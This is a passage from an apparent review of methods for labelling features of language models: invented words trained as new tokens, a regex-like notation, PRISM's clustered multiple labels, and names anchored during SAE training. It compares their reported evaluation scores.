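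## Would new words or a formal notation do better than English?

Short labels are quick to read, but a few words of English can mean several things. Huang and colleagues, who tested GPT-4's most confident labels, cite the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the feature should also fire on question marks. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food, or only what goes on a pizza. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to".

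In conversation, people cope with vague words by using the context or asking what the speaker meant, but someone reading a directory of labels can't do either. Huang and colleagues considered a stricter kind of English, but thought an existing formalism such as a programming language might be better because readers would have to learn the stricter English's rules. Since then, researchers have tried inventing words, writing labels in a special notation, giving each feature several labels, and building names into the model during training.

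### Inventing words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the problem is more fundamental than loose wording, because they start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. For example, a move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised experts, and people have yet to work out the general idea behind it. But people can learn some of these machine concepts. In chess, Schut and colleagues found ideas in the program AlphaZero that were new to people, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

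Hewitt and colleagues propose naming such concepts with new words. As in McDermott's renaming test, a made-up name removes untested expectations, such as that a "sentiment neuron" tracks what people mean by sentiment. They argue that new words are useful even if English can already describe anything given enough words, because long descriptions are hard to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat".

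To teach a model a new word $w$, they add a token to its vocabulary. The token gets its own embedding, $E_w$, which is the list of numbers the model starts from when it reads that token. Each training prompt $x$ contains the new word and comes with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Training changes only the embedding, to minimise

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

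where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the word.

In their first demonstration, Google's model Gemma never met the limit when they asked for 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. It met the limit much more often when they replaced "ensure" in the request with a trained word. Their second demonstration, about variety, had Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing succeeds within ten tries 69% of the time, but Gemma mostly guesses 5 or 7, so it would succeed only about 20% of the time even with 100 tries. A word trained to mean "different from your earlier answers" made the guesses much more varied.

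In both cases, people already had the concept and taught it to the model. The concept behind a third word came from the model. Gemma scored its own answers, and the word was trained on the contrast between those it rated highest and lowest. Answers to requests for "extremely" good responses, in this new sense, averaged 3.8 out of 5 on Gemma's own scale, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When the second kind of request was for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused. We learn something about what Gemma rates badly from that answer, but nothing from the word itself.

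### Using a word without understanding it

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean we understand it. The training pairs fix what the new word refers to, much as the standard metre bar in Paris fixed the length of the metre. Someone who has never seen those pairs can still type the word and get the right kind of answer.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B seven new words for things like short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They then asked Gemma twelve questions about what each word meant, and a stronger model turned the replies into an English instruction. To test the instruction, they used it in place of the new word and checked whether Gemma behaved the same way. On a scale where 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training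 examples, the new words averaged 92%, the English instructions 83%, and the first synonym Gemma gave for each word 25%.

The 83% suggests that English instructions can reproduce most of the effect of these new words. But an instruction can control a model without being an accurate definition. The instruction for wrong answers scored 127%, higher than the new word itself. It calls for things like misspellings, random words and strings of random characters. An answer can be wrong without being garbled, so the instruction would give a reader a poor idea of the concept.

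Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained on one-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, the median fell from 37 to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, and people can use it to get shorter answers without knowing why it works.

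Some of the other odd synonyms may come from the starting point of training, which is the embedding of an ordinary word. For flattery, wrong answers and frequent use of "like", that word was "single". The synonyms Gemma gave for these three include "unique", "small" and "solitary", which seem to come from "single" rather than from how Gemma represents flattery.

New words also don't always work better than English instructions. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two words on the model Mistral 7B. On a similar scale, the word for short answers scored 95.5%, compared with 94.8% for an English instruction. The word for answers suited to children scored 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for the instruction. When both words were in one prompt, the scores fell to 84.5% for short answers and 23.4% for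 answers suited to children. Each word required training only 4,096 numbers, which took about 50 minutes per pass through the examples.

The case for new words is strongest when a concept is hard to put into English. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers that a stronger model would find more probable. It worked 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. It also combined fairly well with new words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, probably because they trained all three words together.

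On inferential-role theories, understanding a word means knowing what follows from it. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral for a child-friendly answer, a "not" child-friendly one and an "anti-" child-friendly one, its answers became steadily more technical, which is some sign of this understanding. The person using the word doesn't learn what follows from it unless somebody explains it.

These words also name ways of answering rather than features. One could presumably train a word for feature 14949 from pairs of texts, one of which activates the feature more than the other, but readers would still need someone to explain what the word meant.

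### A notation for features

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, keep English words but put them in a fixed structure. They model it on regular expressions, which programmers use to describe patterns of characters. The notation has three basic parts:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches exactly the string "color".
- `[:lexeme color:]` also matches other forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
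- `[:field color:]` matches words of that kind, such as "red" and "blue".

In a formal notation, one can put parts in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional with a question mark, or limit a pattern to a context such as politics. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches the word "a", then possibly a colour, then a flower, as in "a red rose" or "a daisy".

The notation requires the labelling model to make a choice that can be left open in English. For feature 14949, it would have to choose between something like `[:symbol forever:]` and `[:field lasting states:]`, which differ on whether the feature should fire on "eternal". But it could still choose wrongly, since examples full of "Hates" would fit either a symbol or a field. The words inside a field can also be vague. `[:field musician:]` described a feature that fires on names like "Taylor Swift", but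 a reader would expect the feature to fire on "guitarist" too.

Boggust and colleagues compared the notation with two kinds of English label, one written with a prompt based on OpenAI's and the other with EleutherAI's. GPT-4o mini wrote and scored all three. These are the average scores for 100 features per layer from a Gemma 2 2B dictionary with about 16,000 features per layer:

| Score | English, OpenAI prompt | English, EleutherAI prompt | Notation |
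|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Purity | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The paper describes the notation as performing on par with English. That is fair for the first kind of English label, except on purity, but the second kind is clearly better than the notation on everything except clarity. GPT-4o mini had to learn the notation from a short description in its prompt, which may have lowered the notation's scores. But with the stronger GPT-4o on a sample of GPT-2 features, the notation still scored 0.12 lower on purity than the better English labels, almost the same gap as before.

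Descriptions in the notation are shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for the better English labels and 55 for the others. They are also more consistent. When the labelling model got different samples of a feature's examples, it wrote the same description 33.6% of the time in the notation, and 12.2% and 0% of the time with the two English prompts. Describing every feature in the GPT-2 dictionaries would cost about 65 dollars in the notation, compared with 54 or 68 in English, so cost is not an obstacle.

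### Testing the notation on people

Boggust and colleagues also ran one of the few studies that test what people can do with a label. They recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and chose 12 GPT-2 features for which both the English label (from the EleutherAI prompt) and the notation were accurate. Each person saw three features described in English and three others in the notation. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. The score was the feature's activity on the best of the three phrases minus its activity on the near miss, so people did well if they knew where the feature stops firing.

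On 9 of the 12 features, people did as well or better with the notation. One feature fires on phrases like "expected to". Its English label added that the phrase often indicates anticipation, so one person wrote a sentence that merely mentions the phrase, thinking it would not activate the feature, but the sentence activated it strongly. The notation, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, gave nobody a reason to make that mistake. For a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", everyone who saw the notation included "p.m." in their phrases, while one reader of the English label left it out.

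English labels did much better than the notation for two features. One of these features responds to days of the week inside full sentences. The notation, `[:field days of the week:]`, led many people to write just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label mentioned "specific events", and people wrote longer phrases that activated the feature more.

The result is encouraging but weak. Only about six people saw each feature in each format. Even if none of the nine results was a tie, coin tosses would favour the notation on at least nine of the 12 features about 7% of the time. The study also used only features that both formats described accurately, so it provides little evidence about typical labels.

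The study also compared a short notation with long English. A short English label, such as "any form of 'expect', followed by 'to'", would probably have prevented the same mistake. Some of the notation's benefit may therefore come from leaving out irrelevant details, which a better prompt could also do in English. Huang and colleagues' worry about special training seems less serious now, at least for experts, because the participants had only a short introduction to the notation and asked more questions about the English labels than about it.

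### Several labels for one feature

A precise label still fails if the feature responds to several unrelated things. The notation can list alternatives, but for very mixed features the lists become incoherent. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that groups a feature's examples before labelling them. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations. An embedding model and a standard clustering method divide the excerpts into five groups of similar texts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro writes a label for each group.

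OpenAI had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. PRISM always produces five labels, so a feature with one meaning should get five similar ones. Kopf and colleagues use the average similarity between the labels to measure how many meanings a feature has.

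Their test of a label is much like clarity, but on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

| Features | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Earlier single label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column isn't a fair comparison with the last, because a method with five attempts will usually get lucky with one. As a control, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels belonging to other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as GPT-4's single labels. PRISM's 0.85 is well above that, so at least one of its labels usually describes something real. But its average label is no better than GPT-4's, and the reader doesn't know which of the five to trust.

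For SAE features, PRISM did no better than single labels written partly from the features' effects on the output. Those scores are all close to chance, which may be partly due to the test. Its published formula, like the formula for clarity, counts ties as failures, which would lower the scores of features that are inactive on most texts.

Human checks of PRISM's labels are very limited. One of the paper's authors labelled the groups for six features without seeing PRISM's labels. For one feature, the author's labels and PRISM's were both mostly about units of time. For a more mixed neuron, the author wrote "separation" and "encryption" where PRISM had "recollection" and "personal experiences". PRISM also needs a strong labelling model, because smaller ones wrote poor or generic labels. Five labels also take longer to read than one.

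### Names built in during training

The last approach changes the SAE itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, train the dictionary so that each feature's direction stays close to the embedding of some token, and that token becomes the feature's name. If $d_i$ is the decoder column of feature $i$ and $w_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, the feature's alignment is its similarity to the nearest token:

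$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v)$$

With $m$ features in the dictionary, the anchor loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a small multiple of this loss. If a column has a similarity of 0.9 to "Street" and a lower similarity to every other token, the feature's name is "Street". This method names features without activating examples or a labelling model.

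The names barely worsened reconstruction. The new dictionaries explained 96.5% of the variance in GPT-2 small's activations and 93.1% in Llama 3.1 8B's, the same as ordinary SAEs. Zhang and colleagues count a feature as aligned if its similarity is at least 0.8. In GPT-2 small, 89% to 94% of features were aligned in every layer except the last, where 68.5% were. No feature of an ordinary SAE was aligned. In Llama, 92.8% were aligned in the first layer, but fewer were in the middle layer they tested, and alignment was unstable in the last.

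These rates cover the whole dictionary, including any features that never fire. Those features don't affect the reconstruction error, so the anchor loss can pull them all the way to a token. The researchers also tried a dictionary made only of exact token embeddings, and it reconstructed activations worse than guessing the average. The few features far from any token may therefore contribute much of the reconstruction accuracy, although the token-only dictionary apparently also lacked the usual offsets.

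Many features share a name. In Llama's first layer, the 119,016 aligned features have 77,371 names between them, or about 1.5 features per name. The paper doesn't give the share of names that belong to more than one feature, but it can be at most 54%, because there are only 41,645 more features than names. The same totals imply that between 35% and 70% of the aligned features share their name with another. Descriptive collision therefore occurs here too, even though the dictionary has exactly as many features as the vocabulary has tokens.

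Nobody has tested whether the names predict when the features fire. In a sentence about a café on Baker Street, active GPT-2 features had names such as "located", "Street" and "corner", but this is a single example chosen for display. The names may be a better guide to how the features affect the output. GPT-2 small uses the same table of token vectors to read tokens and to predict them, so a feature that points towards "Street" should tend to promote that word. Llama uses two different tables, so this may not hold there.

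Zhang and colleagues write that a name "is not a feature explanation" and call naming "a preliminary indexing tool". They say that to show a feature carries some information, takes part in a computation or controls behaviour, researchers need separate evidence for each.

### How the alternatives do on the five tests

The evidence is patchy, partly because each team measured different things:

| Test | New words | Notation | Several labels | Built-in names |
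|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the feature | Needs an English explanation | Should work, by searching the English words inside | Should work, with more words to match | Should work for single words |
| Recognise new instances | Not tested on features | Close to English; promising with people | Better for some neurons, not for SAE features | Not tested |
| Tell it from similar features | Not tested | Similar features tend to get identical descriptions | Not tested | Many features share a name |
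| Predict the effect of changing it | Not tested on features | Worse than the better English labels | Not tested | Not tested |
| Place it in the computation | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The notation tends to give similar features the same description, which makes duplicates easier to find but individual features harder to identify. For example, two Gemma features in different layers both fire on "Advertisement", and both get the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. A researcher who wants a particular one still needs its layer and number.

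A restricted vocabulary can also hide anything it has no word for. Feldhus and Kopf warn that datasets of human-labelled concepts rule out discovering concepts that aren't obvious to people. Built-in names have a similar limit, because each must be a single token, and no single token is an obvious name for a feature that tracks the next rhyme in a poem.

English causes some of the problems with labels, mainly through vague phrases like "related to" and unnecessary detail, and more careful wording could avoid much of this. But most of the problems come from the evidence behind the labels. The notation and PRISM both rely on activating examples, as most English labels do. Boggust and colleagues suggest that future notations could distinguish features that respond to input from features that affect output. Such a notation could describe a feature's effect, but someone would still have to measure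 that effect.
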